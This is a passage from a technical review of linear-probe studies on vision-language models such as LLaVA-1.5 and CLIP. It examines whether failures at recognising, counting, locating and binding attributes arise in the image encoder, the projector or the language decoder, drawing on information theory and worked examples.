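Chandhok and colleagues conclude that recognition and counting fail because the breed and the count are "lost in the language decoder", after the encoder has captured them and the projector has passed them on. They trace the failure to training. Only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's tuning data (0.17%) concern dog breeds, so the projector and the decoder had little opportunity to learn which image vectors go with "basset" and which with "bloodhound".

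They blame the encoder for poor results on spatial relations. They note that spatial descriptions make up only 0.2% of LAION-2B, the captioned images behind an open version of CLIP, but about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's tuning data, which could explain why LLaVA-1.5 improves on its encoder. The LAION figure is weak evidence because LLaVA's encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from a different dataset. They also suggest that LLaVA-NeXT did worse because the spatial share of its tuning data fell to about 26%, but that seems a small change to explain a 25-point drop in accuracy.

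The decoder part of this account contradicts an influential earlier paper. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that vision-language models fail on simple visual questions because CLIP does not encode the relevant details. The paper tested this with visual questions rather than linear probes. Tong, Liu and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes as nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, encodes as clearly different (similarity below 0.6). For each of 150 such pairs, they wrote a question about the visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both images, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, while LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs.

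Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same types as CLIP. The correlation was above 0.7, but it is quite uncertain because it is based on only nine points. They tested the encoder's effect more directly by giving LLaVA tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2, which raised its score from 5.5% to 16.7%. The same change raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or about five more pairs out of 150.

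The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tong and colleagues collected images that CLIP handles badly, so their benchmark shows that such images exist and that models make mistakes on them, but not how common they are. Chandhok and colleagues used ordinary test images. The measurements also differ. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a linear probe may well be able to separate them. High similarity shows that CLIP gives a difference little weight, but the difference may still be encoded.

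The same caution applies to spatial relations, where the two studies agree. LLaVA-1.5 receives the image only through the encoder's tokens, and it answered up to 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, far more than Vicuna did without an image. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found a sharper contrast on photographs of two objects. When the choice was between "left" and "right", CLIP's matching was correct 49.0% of the time and LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, was correct 96.6% of the time. The tokens must therefore encode the relation in a form that a probe on their average does not detect.

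### A decoder probe that recovered the classes

For recognition, the most direct challenge to the claim that the decoder loses information is *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that also probed LLaVA-1.5. It began from the same puzzle. Without a list of options, LLaVA-1.5 named the right ImageNet category for 22.8% of photographs, while its own encoder got 74.8% by matching images to captions.

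To check whether the information disappears on the way, they gave LLaVA-1.5 each photograph with the question "What type of object is in this photo?" and took the hidden states of the last decoder layer before the model had written anything. One probe read only the final token of the prompt, a colon, which is the answer position. Another read the average of all the tokens in the prompt, image and text together. They trained a comparison probe on the CLIP encoder. The results, in percent, were:

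| Image collection | Encoder probe | Decoder probe, answer position | Decoder probe, average of prompt | Response, no options given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 85.2 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 22.8 |
| Flowers102 (102 classes) | 98.6 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 5.9 |
| Stanford Cars (196 classes) | 91.5 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 0.0 |
| Caltech101 (101 classes) | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 47.1 |

The decoder probes score 8 to 11 points below the encoder probe on ImageNet and on cars, so some information does become harder to read. But most of what a linear probe could find in the encoder was still available at the end of the decoder, and the model's answers were far less accurate than the decoder probes. The probe scores are all somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues report the best validation result from each training run. The 0.0% for the model's answers on cars understates its ability, because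 a reply counted only if it contained the full class name, and GPT-4 scored just 0.1% under that rule.

They also trained probes on single positions, using Flowers102. The probe at the very start of the prompt, before the image, scored 0.7%, as expected because those hidden states cannot depend on the picture. Probes on image tokens, at positions 100 to 500, scored between 17.1% and 25.8%, while probes on the last three tokens scored 84.0%, 85.8% and 94.5%. The kind of flower was much easier to read from the end of the prompt than from any single image token tested. Probing only position 300 would have given 25.0% and suggested that the decoder had lost this information.

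Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's failure to use the information it has to training data, as Chandhok and colleagues do, but with more evidence. They counted how often each ImageNet class name appears in LLaVA-1.5's training text. The model scored 82.7% on classes with more than 10,000 mentions and 3.0% on those with fewer than ten. Its encoder showed no such pattern, so the rare classes were not simply harder to recognize visually.

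LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose to 85.7%, level with the encoder probe, after further training on ImageNet that changed only the projector. The decoder was the same as before, so it was able to name these classes once the projector's output changed. The projector had been trained on more than a million new labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the original projected tokens were already usable. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the decoder inevitably loses fine detail. Training on captions that mentioned the class worked nearly as well as training on labels alone, with 92.0% accuracy against 97.6% on flowers.

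### Which tokens the decoder probe averaged

Two groups probed the output of the same 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. One probe identified only 25.9% of dogs from fifteen breeds, while the other identified 82.8% of cars from 196 models. The images and training details differed, but telling apart 196 car models should not be easier than telling apart fifteen dog breeds. The width of the decoder's hidden states doesn't explain the low accuracy on dogs either, since the projected tokens are equally wide and a probe on them reached 88.7% with the same dog photographs.

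The likelier explanation is the choice of tokens. Zhang and colleagues probed the prompt, before the model had generated an answer. Chandhok and colleagues describe probing the "output response tokens" and averaging them. They had asked LLaVA-1.5 to reply in one word, so the average would cover the few tokens of that word. The hidden states there mostly reflect what the model has just written and is about to write. If the model sees a bloodhound and writes "basset", the probe receives vectors for "basset", regardless of what the decoder's earlier states encoded about bloodhounds.

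The scores fit this explanation. If the probe mainly reads the written word, it should score about as well as the response, and in the LLaVA models it usually does. On counting, both scores are 81.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 81.2% for LLaVA-NeXT. On birds, LLaVA-1.5 has 34.1% and 34.6%. On spatial relations, both scores are 37.6% for LLaVA-NeXT. Separate measurements of what the decoder represents and what it writes would not normally agree so closely.

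The exceptions are mostly in the BLIP family. A probe on InstructBLIP's decoder identified 60.7% of the birds, while the model's text responses were right for 13.0%. For BLIP-2 on dogs, the figures were 58.1% and 23.5%. Chandhok and colleagues interpret gaps like these as a sign that a model represents the answer but fails to output it. Another possibility is that these models, which tend to produce longer replies, make consistent mistakes. If InstructBLIP wrote "small blue bird" for every lazuli bunting, its response would be wrong each time, but a probe could still learn which species goes with that phrase.

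The 25.9% for dogs may reflect only that the model wrote the wrong breed, which the response score already established, so it cannot show that the decoder lost the breed. A probe at the answer position, using the same fifteen breeds and the same training photographs, would settle the question.

The same objection applies to counting, where evidence from later models points the same way. *RepProbe* (2026), which tests counting of repeated actions in video, found that linear probes at the last prompt token recovered the count more accurately than the models reported it. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) found that probes at the answer position could read the direction between two sets of coloured points with 80% to 86% accuracy in four open models, including LLaVA-NeXT. The models themselves answered such questions at close to chance.

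## Why can accuracy rise or fall between spaces?

The decoder of a vision-language model receives the image only through the encoder, so it cannot contain more information about the image than the encoder passes on. Probe accuracy still often rises between the encoder and the decoder. When Chandhok and colleagues probed LLaVA-1.5 on spatial relations, accuracy rose from about 50% on the encoder to 61% on the decoder. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, found a much larger rise in Ovis2.5, a small open model. A probe on the image encoder identified which of a truck's two blinkers was on in 57.7% of test images, where guessing gives 50%. A probe at the answer position in the decoder's last layer was right every time.

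Accuracy can rise or fall between spaces because a probe measures how much information a linear classifier can extract from the vectors it receives, not how much the space contains.

### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the property, X the image, E the encoder's output and P the projected tokens. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The encoder computes E from X alone, and the projector computes P from E alone, so

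I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; P)

This is the data processing inequality. Anyone who has the encoder's output can run the projector on it, so any prediction possible from P is also possible from E. The two sides are equal if the projector's step can be undone.

The decoder also receives the question, Q, so its hidden states D obey a weaker limit, I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; P, Q). If every image comes with the same question, Q adds nothing and D cannot contain more about the property than P does. If the questions vary, D can contain much more. For example, if the label is the colour of whichever object the question mentions, a probe on the projected tokens can only guess which object that is, while a probe on the decoder can use information from the question.

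The chain also has to match the architecture. Qwen3-VL sends features from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of its encoder into the decoder through separate projectors, so the decoder may contain details that the last encoder layer has lost.

Ovis2.5 passes on only the last encoder layer, and the question about the blinkers was the same for every image. Since the decoder probe made no mistakes, the inequality implies that the encoder's output contained the state of the blinkers, even though the probe on that output scored 57.7%.

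### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. They define

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

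I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label y given x, and ∅ means that the predictor gets no input. I_V, called V-information, measures how much X improves the best prediction available from the predictors in V. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V equals mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, H_V(Y | X) is the cross-entropy of the best possible linear probe.

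V-information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To a reader with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text and the plain text are equally informative about the message's topic. A program that can only process ordinary language can extract almost nothing about the topic until the text is decrypted, so decryption creates usable information. In the same way, a decoder layer can make it easy for a linear probe to read a property that the probe would otherwise miss.

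True V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require the family of predictors to include some that ignore their input. But an estimate from a finite sample can be negative if the probe overfits its training data, which would explain the poor cross-entropies in *Cosine Misleads*.

### A label that is the product of two features

In this example, each image contains two shapes, each red or blue. The variable a is +1 if the left shape is red and −1 if it is blue, and b is defined the same way for the right shape. The four combinations are equally common. The hidden state is the vector (a, b), and the label is the product ab, which is +1 if the colours match and −1 if they don't.

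The hidden state determines the label exactly, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But the usable information for logistic regression is zero, because the label has zero correlation with a and with b. The loss is therefore lowest when all the weights are zero, and the probe gives each label a probability of 50% for every image.

A linear threshold chosen only to minimise mistakes can do better. Predicting "match" only when a + b > 1 is right for three of the four combinations, or 75%. No linear rule gets all four right, because for any score s = w₁a + w₂b + c, the scores of the two matching combinations add up to 2c, and so do those of the two mismatched ones. A perfect rule would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative.

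If a layer adds the product as a third coordinate, giving (a, b, ab), the probe reaches 100% accuracy. One feed-forward step can compute this coordinate with two units, because ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1.

The same arithmetic can lower a probe's accuracy without removing information. Suppose a layer replaces (a, b) with (a, ab), where a and b are each ±1 and b is the colour of the right shape. Multiplying the two new entries recovers b, but a logistic regression probe for b drops from 100% accuracy to chance.

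*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes probes on a model that had learned Othello from records of games. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A disc's colour is the product of whose disc it is and which colour moves next. Anyone who had probed only for black or white would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

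Accuracy can also rise without the model having learned to compute the property, because wide non-linear layers make many properties easier to read, even with random weights. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a random transformation and then an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

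An untrained copy of the same architecture is therefore a useful baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues drew artificial scenes and predicted the positions of the people and animals in them from the vectors of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. Linear regression explained 88% of the variance with the trained encoder and 33% with an untrained one. After they tuned the penalty on the regression weights, the untrained encoder reached 66%. Much of the position information that the probe recovered therefore did not depend on training, although the trained encoder still gave clearly better predictions for the small animals.

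### What averaging erases

Suppose an image has 576 patches. One contains a cat and has the vector c, another contains a dog and has the vector d, and the other 574 show background and have the vector g. The patch vectors carry no information about position. With the cat on the left and the dog on the right, the average is

(c + d + 574g) / 576

Swapping the animals gives the same average. No probe, linear or not, can use this average to tell the two images apart, so accuracy is 50% if both images are equally common. The full table of patch vectors still contains the answer, because the order of its rows shows where each animal is.

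Real patch vectors contain information about position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) tests this by training linear probes on individual patch vectors from 5,000 images to predict which of 256 grid positions each came from. But position information that the encoder simply adds to the content is lost in averaging. If c and d are the content vectors of two patches, and l and r are the vectors for "left" and "right", then (c + l) + (d + r) equals (d + l) + (c + r). The averages differ only if the encoder does more than add content and position, so that "cat on the left" has a component of its own.

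DINOv3 seems to do some of this, since the average of its patch vectors explained 82% of the variance in position in Kutluozen and colleagues' scenes. Other evidence shows a greater loss of spatial information. In *SpaRRTa*, Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) rendered realistic scenes, discarded those in which the direction was ambiguous, and trained probes to classify whether one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. They compared probes on a global summary of the image with probes that learn how much weight to give each patch. They found that the encoders hold spatial information mainly in individual patches and that global pooling largely obscures it.

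The rise in LLaVA-1.5's spatial accuracy has two possible explanations. The decoder may compute a relation that the encoder's vectors contain only in non-linear form, or its attention may collect information from separate patches that the encoder probe had averaged together. Training on spatial descriptions can enable the decoder to do either, but it cannot restore a relation that the encoder has removed.

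### Why a score falls

A lower score in a later space can have several causes besides the differences in probe capacity discussed earlier:

- **The model has discarded the information.** This is the usual interpretation, and sometimes the right one. The probes in *From Edges to Depth* (2026) read object boundaries best at layers 5–6 of an image classifier and depth best at layer 8, and both scores collapsed at layer 12. Training had rewarded the network only for naming the image's class.
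- **A layer has re-encoded the property in a non-linear form**, as in the step from (a, b) to (a, ab).
- **The information has moved to other tokens.** Zhang and colleagues' flower probes, which did far better at the answer position than at any image token they tested, are an example.
- **Pooling has erased it.** This can happen in one space and not in another, even if researchers average the tokens in both.

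A failed linear probe does not show which of these causes is responsible, but further probes can narrow them down. If a later space receives the image only through an earlier one, a high score in the later space means the earlier one had not lost the information. Probes at other positions can find information that has moved, and probes on unpooled tokens can test whether averaging caused the failure.

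A non-linear probe can test whether information has been re-encoded in a non-linear form. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports this test on text-only questions. Non-linear probes were more accurate overall than linear ones, but for Qwen2.5-VL-7B both showed accuracy rising over layers 1–20 and falling over layers 21–28. Non-linear re-encoding is therefore unlikely to explain the late fall, although the information may have moved to another token. Even if a flexible probe fails, the information may still be present, just as an encrypted message still contains information that a small network trained on a few thousand examples could not recover.

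### Presence, position and orientation in driving scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues tracked four kinds of property through every layer of six small vision-language models, two of which are versions of the same model. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make sets of images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present or whether a truck's left or right blinker was on. A probe therefore could not succeed by relying on the background.

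Each object appeared at distances from 5 to 50 metres. For most properties, the probes at each distance trained on 400 images per class and were tested on 50 per class from an unseen simulated town. One set of encoder probes used the average of all the image tokens. Another set, for the spatial and orientation tasks, used separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, joined into one vector.

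The table shows the range of probe accuracy across the six models, in percent, at 5 metres, or 10 metres for the side of the road. The encoder probes use the average of all patches in the last layer.

| Property | Guessing | Image encoder | Decoder's last layer, answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 93.1–99.8 | 94.8–100.0 |
| Number of pedestrians, 0 to 4 | 20 | 61.3–74.4 | 82.2–88.9 |
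| Which blinker is on | 50 | 52.8–57.7 | 89.2–100.0 |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 50 | 62.6–73.6 | 97.9–100.0 |
| Direction a pedestrian faces | 50 | 56.2–70.8 | 60.5–66.7 |
| Direction a bicycle faces | 50 | 70.1–86.2 | 75.0–87.0 |

Linear probes can decode presence almost everywhere. The score for the blinkers jumped within one or two of the decoder's middle layers, but the encoder already held the answer in the layout of the patches. When the researchers kept left and right separate, the encoder probe was right for about 92% of images in Ovis2.5 and 86% in Qwen3-VL. The decoder then put the answer in a form that a linear probe could read from one token.

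The direction a pedestrian faces did not make that transition. At 5 metres, probes on the separate left and right averages could partly detect it in the encoder's middle layers, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but no decoder probe in the table exceeded 67%. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that at short distances the decoder is the main bottleneck for orientation. The bicycle results are less clear. Probes on the plain average already reached up to 86.2%, so some of that information must survive without the layout. With 100 test images for a two-way task, differences of a few points between the columns are also too small to interpret.

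Probe accuracy fell with distance. Probes for presence were nearly perfect from 5 to 20 metres in the later encoder layers and weaker from 30 to 50 metres. Probes for the blinkers and for orientation were poor from 20 metres on. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the encoder, because the accuracy gap between near and far objects appears there.

Averaging may account for part of that gap. At 30 metres, the box around a pedestrian measured 49 × 92 pixels in an image of 1,920 × 1,080, or about 0.2% of the area. Even if the patches on the pedestrian encoded it perfectly, they would barely shift the average. An object ten times farther away covers about a hundredth of the area. At 50 metres, the probe's accuracy for presence in Ovis2.5 rose by 32 points between the first and last decoder layers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This suggests that the encoder's output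 contained more information than the probe could read from its average. Averaging doesn't explain the low accuracy for blinkers at long range, though, because accuracy stayed low in the decoder too, where the probe also read the answer position without averaging it, so those details may have been lost.

### Must everything be linear at the last layer?

Theodoridis and colleagues treat the decoder's last layer as a special case because, after the final normalisation, the hidden state passes only through a matrix that gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary item. They argue that any information still in non-linear form at that point "cannot influence the model's output". If they are right, a failed probe there is much stronger evidence that the model cannot use the property than a failed probe anywhere else. The argument also supports their distinction between perceptual failures, where the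 property is not linearly decodable at the last layer, and cognitive failures, where it is decodable but the model answers wrongly. For example, InternVL3.5 shows a cognitive failure on blinkers, with probe accuracy of 99.9% and response accuracy of 50.0%.

The argument holds if the model must choose between fixed single-token answers. The model chooses "Left" over "Right" when the logit for "Left" is higher, and the difference between the two logits is a linear function of the hidden state. The model's response is therefore a linear classifier with weights from the vocabulary matrix, so the best possible linear probe at that position must be at least as accurate.

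But the output is linear only up to the logits. The model then picks the highest of about 150,000 logits or converts them to probabilities, and neither step is linear. In the example of the two coloured shapes, a final hidden state of (a, b, 1) could give a logit of a + b for "same", −a − b for "Same", and always 1 for "different".

| Left shape | Right shape | "same" | "Same" | "different" | Answer |
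|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 2 | −2 | 1 | same |
| blue | blue | −2 | 2 | 1 | Same |
| red | blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |
| blue | red | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |

This model answers every question correctly if the grader ignores capitalization, yet no linear probe on the same hidden state can exceed 75% accuracy, and logistic regression stays at chance. The property reaches the output, even though a linear probe can't fully recover it, because it depends on several logits together.

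This example is artificial, but properties also spread over several logits in real models. To investigate cognitive failures, Theodoridis and colleagues fitted a sparse logistic regression to the logits of the whole vocabulary. In many cases it nearly closed the gap between the probe and the model's answers by combining words similar in meaning to the right and wrong answers, such as several variants of "none" and "yes". That regression is still linear in the hidden state, so it doesn't demonstrate the non-linear case. However, Lee and colleagues report that researchers have found non-linear representations most often in the last layer. For example, the numbers in two-digit addition lie along a spiral in the last layer of some text models.

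A failed last-layer probe is therefore good evidence when the answers are short and come from a fixed list, as in the driving questions. It is weaker evidence when the answers are open, because a model can word them in many ways.

### Why linear probes work as often as they do

Nothing forces a network to store properties in linear form, so the success of linear probes needs an explanation. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute this success to the architecture of language models. Attention copies information between tokens through linear maps, and the vocabulary matrix is also linear. They prove that any property the model reads through such a map must lie in the same set of directions in every context. If the map reads the property from a hidden state h as w · h, two hidden states with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

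The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests because its definition of a property requires that a linear map can recover it. It describes the form that linearly readable properties take, but doesn't show that every property the model uses is linearly readable.

They trained a small transformer on modular division, with a non-linear network in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In others, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. A model with a non-linear output network can therefore learn linearly decodable hidden states, but does not have to.

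*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a complementary account, in which a hidden state binds each item to a role, such as "cat" to "subject", and a linear probe extracts the item in one role. Probes built directly from this structure largely matched trained ones on digit sequences and simple sentences. If this account extends to images, a binding of "cat" to "left" would survive averaging.

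Saurez and colleagues' account also suggests that linear probes should be least reliable for properties that affect the model through non-linear steps, such as the part of attention that determines how much weight each token gets. Their theory excludes these properties. The two-layer projector in LLaVA-1.5 is also non-linear. If developers train an image encoder through such a projector, the theory does not imply that everything the projector can use will be linearly decodable from the encoder's output.

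## What do probes on text encoders show?

A probe on a text encoder tests only whether the encoder's output preserves information stated in the caption. If the caption is "red cube and blue sphere", a few lines of code can find the colour of the cube. A probe on an image encoder's output is a harder test, because that encoder has to extract from pixels that there is a cube, that something is red, and that the red thing is the cube.

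If a text probe scores 1.00 and an image probe scores 0.96, that does not show that the model understands colour better from text than from images. The scores are comparable only if the inputs are paired, with a caption that fully describes each scene.

### Reading the colour of the cube

Koishigarina and colleagues ran a paired experiment to explain a known weakness of CLIP. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often matches it to "a blue square and an orange triangle". Researchers call this bag-of-words behaviour because the model seems to register the words or concepts but not which ones belong together.

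They rendered 5,000 scenes in the style of CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of coloured solids on a plain background. Each scene held two different shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), each in one of eight colours, with random positions, sizes and materials. Every caption took the form "red cube and blue sphere". They passed the scenes and captions through CLIP ViT-L/14 and trained two probes per shape, one on the image vectors and one on the caption vectors, to predict that shape's colour. They then tested CLIP directly by checking whether each image's vector was closer to the vector of the correct caption or to that of a caption with the colours swapped.

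| Scenes | Image probe | Text probe | CLIP's choice between the two captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, two solids | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| PUG:SPAR, two animals | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| PUG:SPARE, two animals | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Guessing gives 0.50 in the last column. The high image score on PUG:SPAR is suspect because the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right always red or stone, so a probe could succeed by detecting which side the animal is on. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut, and the image probe still reached 0.95.

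They also increased the number of solids from two to ten. The text probes stayed above 0.8, while the image probes fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. A crowded scene can contain several cubes, and a prediction counted as correct only if it named the colours of all of them, so 0.6 is still well above guessing. Some gap is expected, because each object in a caption has its own words, whereas objects in an image overlap.

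In another test, a linear classifier had to tell whether an image of many green spheres and red cubes also contained a single red sphere. The same colours and shapes are present either way, so a list of them would not be enough to solve the task. The classifier was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, though each score has a standard error of about four points because there were only 100 test images per setting. Matching the images to captions stayed at chance.

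### What the scores have to beat

Guessing among eight colours gives 12.5%, but that is too low a bar for this experiment. Suppose a vector records which two colours are in the scene and nothing about which object has which. A probe for the cube's colour can then narrow the choice to two. In one CLEVR scene in eight both objects have the same colour, so the probe would be right in

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56%

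of scenes. Only a score above 56% is evidence of binding, the link between an attribute and its object. (The same sum could produce the 0.56 in the matching test from pure guessing, if the researchers counted scenes with two objects of one colour as correct, since swapping the colours leaves those captions unchanged.)

As a control of this kind, Koishigarina and colleagues reset CLIP's encoders to random weights, trained them only to identify which colours an input contains, and ran the same probes. The probes scored 0.66 on images and 0.85 on text. Both scores are above 0.56, so even these encoders kept some information about which colour went where, and the text encoder kept a good deal.

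CLIP's image probe scores 30 points above this control, and its text probe scores 15 points above it. The text probe has the higher raw score, but the image probe is better evidence that CLIP's training produced binding. Much of what the text probe reads seems to be available in any encoder that processes words in order, with little help from training.

How the researchers divided the data also affects what the scores mean. According to the appendix, they held out combinations of two objects, putting 19 of CLEVR's 192 combinations in the test set. "Brown cube and red cylinder" might appear only in testing, but brown cubes appear in training next to other objects. The main text instead says that each pairing of an attribute with an object appears in only one part of the data. Taken literally, this would make the task impossible, because the cube probe could not learn to predict "red" if no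 red cube appeared in training.

The probes therefore show that the cube's colour can be read regardless of what is beside it, which is a fair test of binding. They don't show that CLIP could bind a colour and a shape that never appeared together in the probe's training data. Since every caption has the same form, the score of 1.00 for text is also little evidence about sentences that express the same facts in a different order.

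### Directions that do not line up

The image vector and the caption vector both contain the binding, yet comparing them fails to use it. A small example shows how this can happen. Let *s* be +1 for a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere and −1 for the scene with the colours swapped, and let *r* be the same number for a caption. Suppose the two encoders produce

image vector: (*c*, *s*, 0)

caption vector: (*c*, 0, *r*)

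where *c* stands for everything that the two scenes share, such as the presence of red, blue, a cube and a sphere. A probe on the image reads the second entry and is always right. A probe on the caption reads the third and is always right too. But CLIP compares the vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, which gives *c*² for the correct caption and *c*² for the swapped one. The binding sits in a different direction in each space, so it cancels out of the comparison.

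CLIP's training batches rarely include the same caption with its colours swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that training therefore did not push the image and text encoders to store the pairing of colours and objects in the same way.

They tested this by comparing the weights of the probes. On CLEVR the cosine similarity between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights was 0.20, and on the two animal collections it was 0.18 and 0.09. This is suggestive, but two probes can succeed with quite different weights when several entries of a vector carry the same information. A stronger test is to realign the spaces and see whether the matching improves. They kept both encoders frozen and trained a single matrix *A* that acts on the caption vector *v* before the comparison with the image vector *u*:

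score = *u* · (*Av*)

In the small example, an *A* that swaps the second and third entries is enough. The score becomes *c*² + *sr*, which is higher for the correct caption.

The matrix was trained to score each true caption above others, including versions with the colours swapped. CLIP's accuracy on held-out CLEVR combinations rose from 0.58 to 0.95, and on PUG:SPARE from 0.50 to 0.94. Retraining all 428 million of CLIP's weights gave only slightly higher accuracy, 1.00 on both. The similarity between the image and text probes' weights on CLEVR rose from 0.20 to 0.75. A matrix cannot add information, so the image and text vectors must both have contained the binding already.

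The matrix helped less on ordinary photographs. With a smaller CLIP model and a matrix trained on captions of everyday scenes, accuracy rose only from 0.63 to 0.69 on a test of which attribute belongs to which object, but from 0.63 to 0.82 on a test of relations between objects. The matrix also reduced the model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by caption from 0.56 to 0.46, so the realignment seems to have traded some information about single objects for information about pairs.

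The matrix also failed on new pairings, scoring 1.29% on an earlier dataset that keeps some colour-shape pairs out of training entirely. A fully fine-tuned CLIP from the earlier work scored 0.25%. One possible reason is that CLIP gives each pairing its own direction. A "red cube" direction that is not simply "red" plus "cube" would preserve binding, but a matrix that had never seen a brown cube in training would not have learned to align the brown-cube direction.

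*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tests for a related structure by measuring how much of the variation among the vectors of two-object scenes can be explained by adding two object vectors. If each object's vector were only the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, swapping the two objects' colours would not change the total, so the sum would not show which colour belonged to which shape. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), the text vector of a single described object found images with the right attributes almost perfectly. Combining object vectors worked poorly for search: averaging the vectors of several objects into one query put the right image in the top ten for 9.4% of queries, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP.

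### What text encoders lose

The colour probes overstate how much information CLIP's text encoder retains, because the captions contain two objects, eight colours and one sentence pattern. Other experiments test whether it can retain much more.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained T5-large, a text-generating network, to reconstruct a caption from the single vector a text encoder produces for it. They trained it on about three million web captions and tested it on captions they had written themselves, many of them odd, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that common sense would not help. The table gives the percentage of captions reproduced word for word for CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in the colour experiment, and for SBERT, a sentence encoder trained without images.

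| Kind of caption | CLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 81.8 | 91.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 17.8 | 44.8 |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Over all captions without numbers or negations, CLIP averaged 28.5% and SBERT 41.6%. To check that a single vector can hold such sentences, Kamath and colleagues also trained an encoder so that T5 could decode its output. This encoder reached 92.9%. For captions that depend on attaching the right attribute to the right object, when the network recovered all the right words from CLIP's vector, it put them in the wrong order 55.5% of the time.

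That is about what a coin toss would give, whereas the colour probe scored perfectly on the same encoder. Differences between the probes can explain the gap. The linear probe was trained on captions exactly like the test captions and had to choose among eight colours. The T5 network was trained on web captions, had not seen the test patterns before, and had to produce every word. It also had biases from its earlier training on text, which may favour "a dog chasing a cat" over the reverse. On colours at least, a simpler probe with more relevant training examples could find information that the T5 network often missed.

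Reconstruction accuracy still predicts how well the full CLIP model matches images to captions. Kamath and colleagues collected pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". CLIP scored on a pair only if it chose the right photograph for both captions. When the T5 network reconstructed either caption incorrectly, CLIP scored zero on 96% of pairs, and when it reconstructed both correctly, CLIP still scored zero on 59%. Correct matching therefore appears to almost always require the text embedding to keep the caption's content, but keeping it is often not enough. This fits the finding that two spaces can both contain a property without sharing a representation of it. Part of the link between reconstruction and matching may arise because relations such as "before" and "after" are uncommon in image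 captions, so both of CLIP's encoders had few examples to learn them from.

*Seeing Syntax* (Dumpala, Arps et al., 2024) tests whether text encoders represent grammar, using a linear probe on the hidden state of every word at every layer. One matrix predicts each word's grammatical role. Another maps the words into a smaller space, where the distance between two words should match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probe then builds the whole tree, and its score is the percentage of words it attaches to the correct word with the correct role.

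| Text encoder | What it trained on | Before the first layer | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Filling in missing words | 34.5 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| FLAVA | Matching images to captions, and filling in missing words and image patches | 32.3 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
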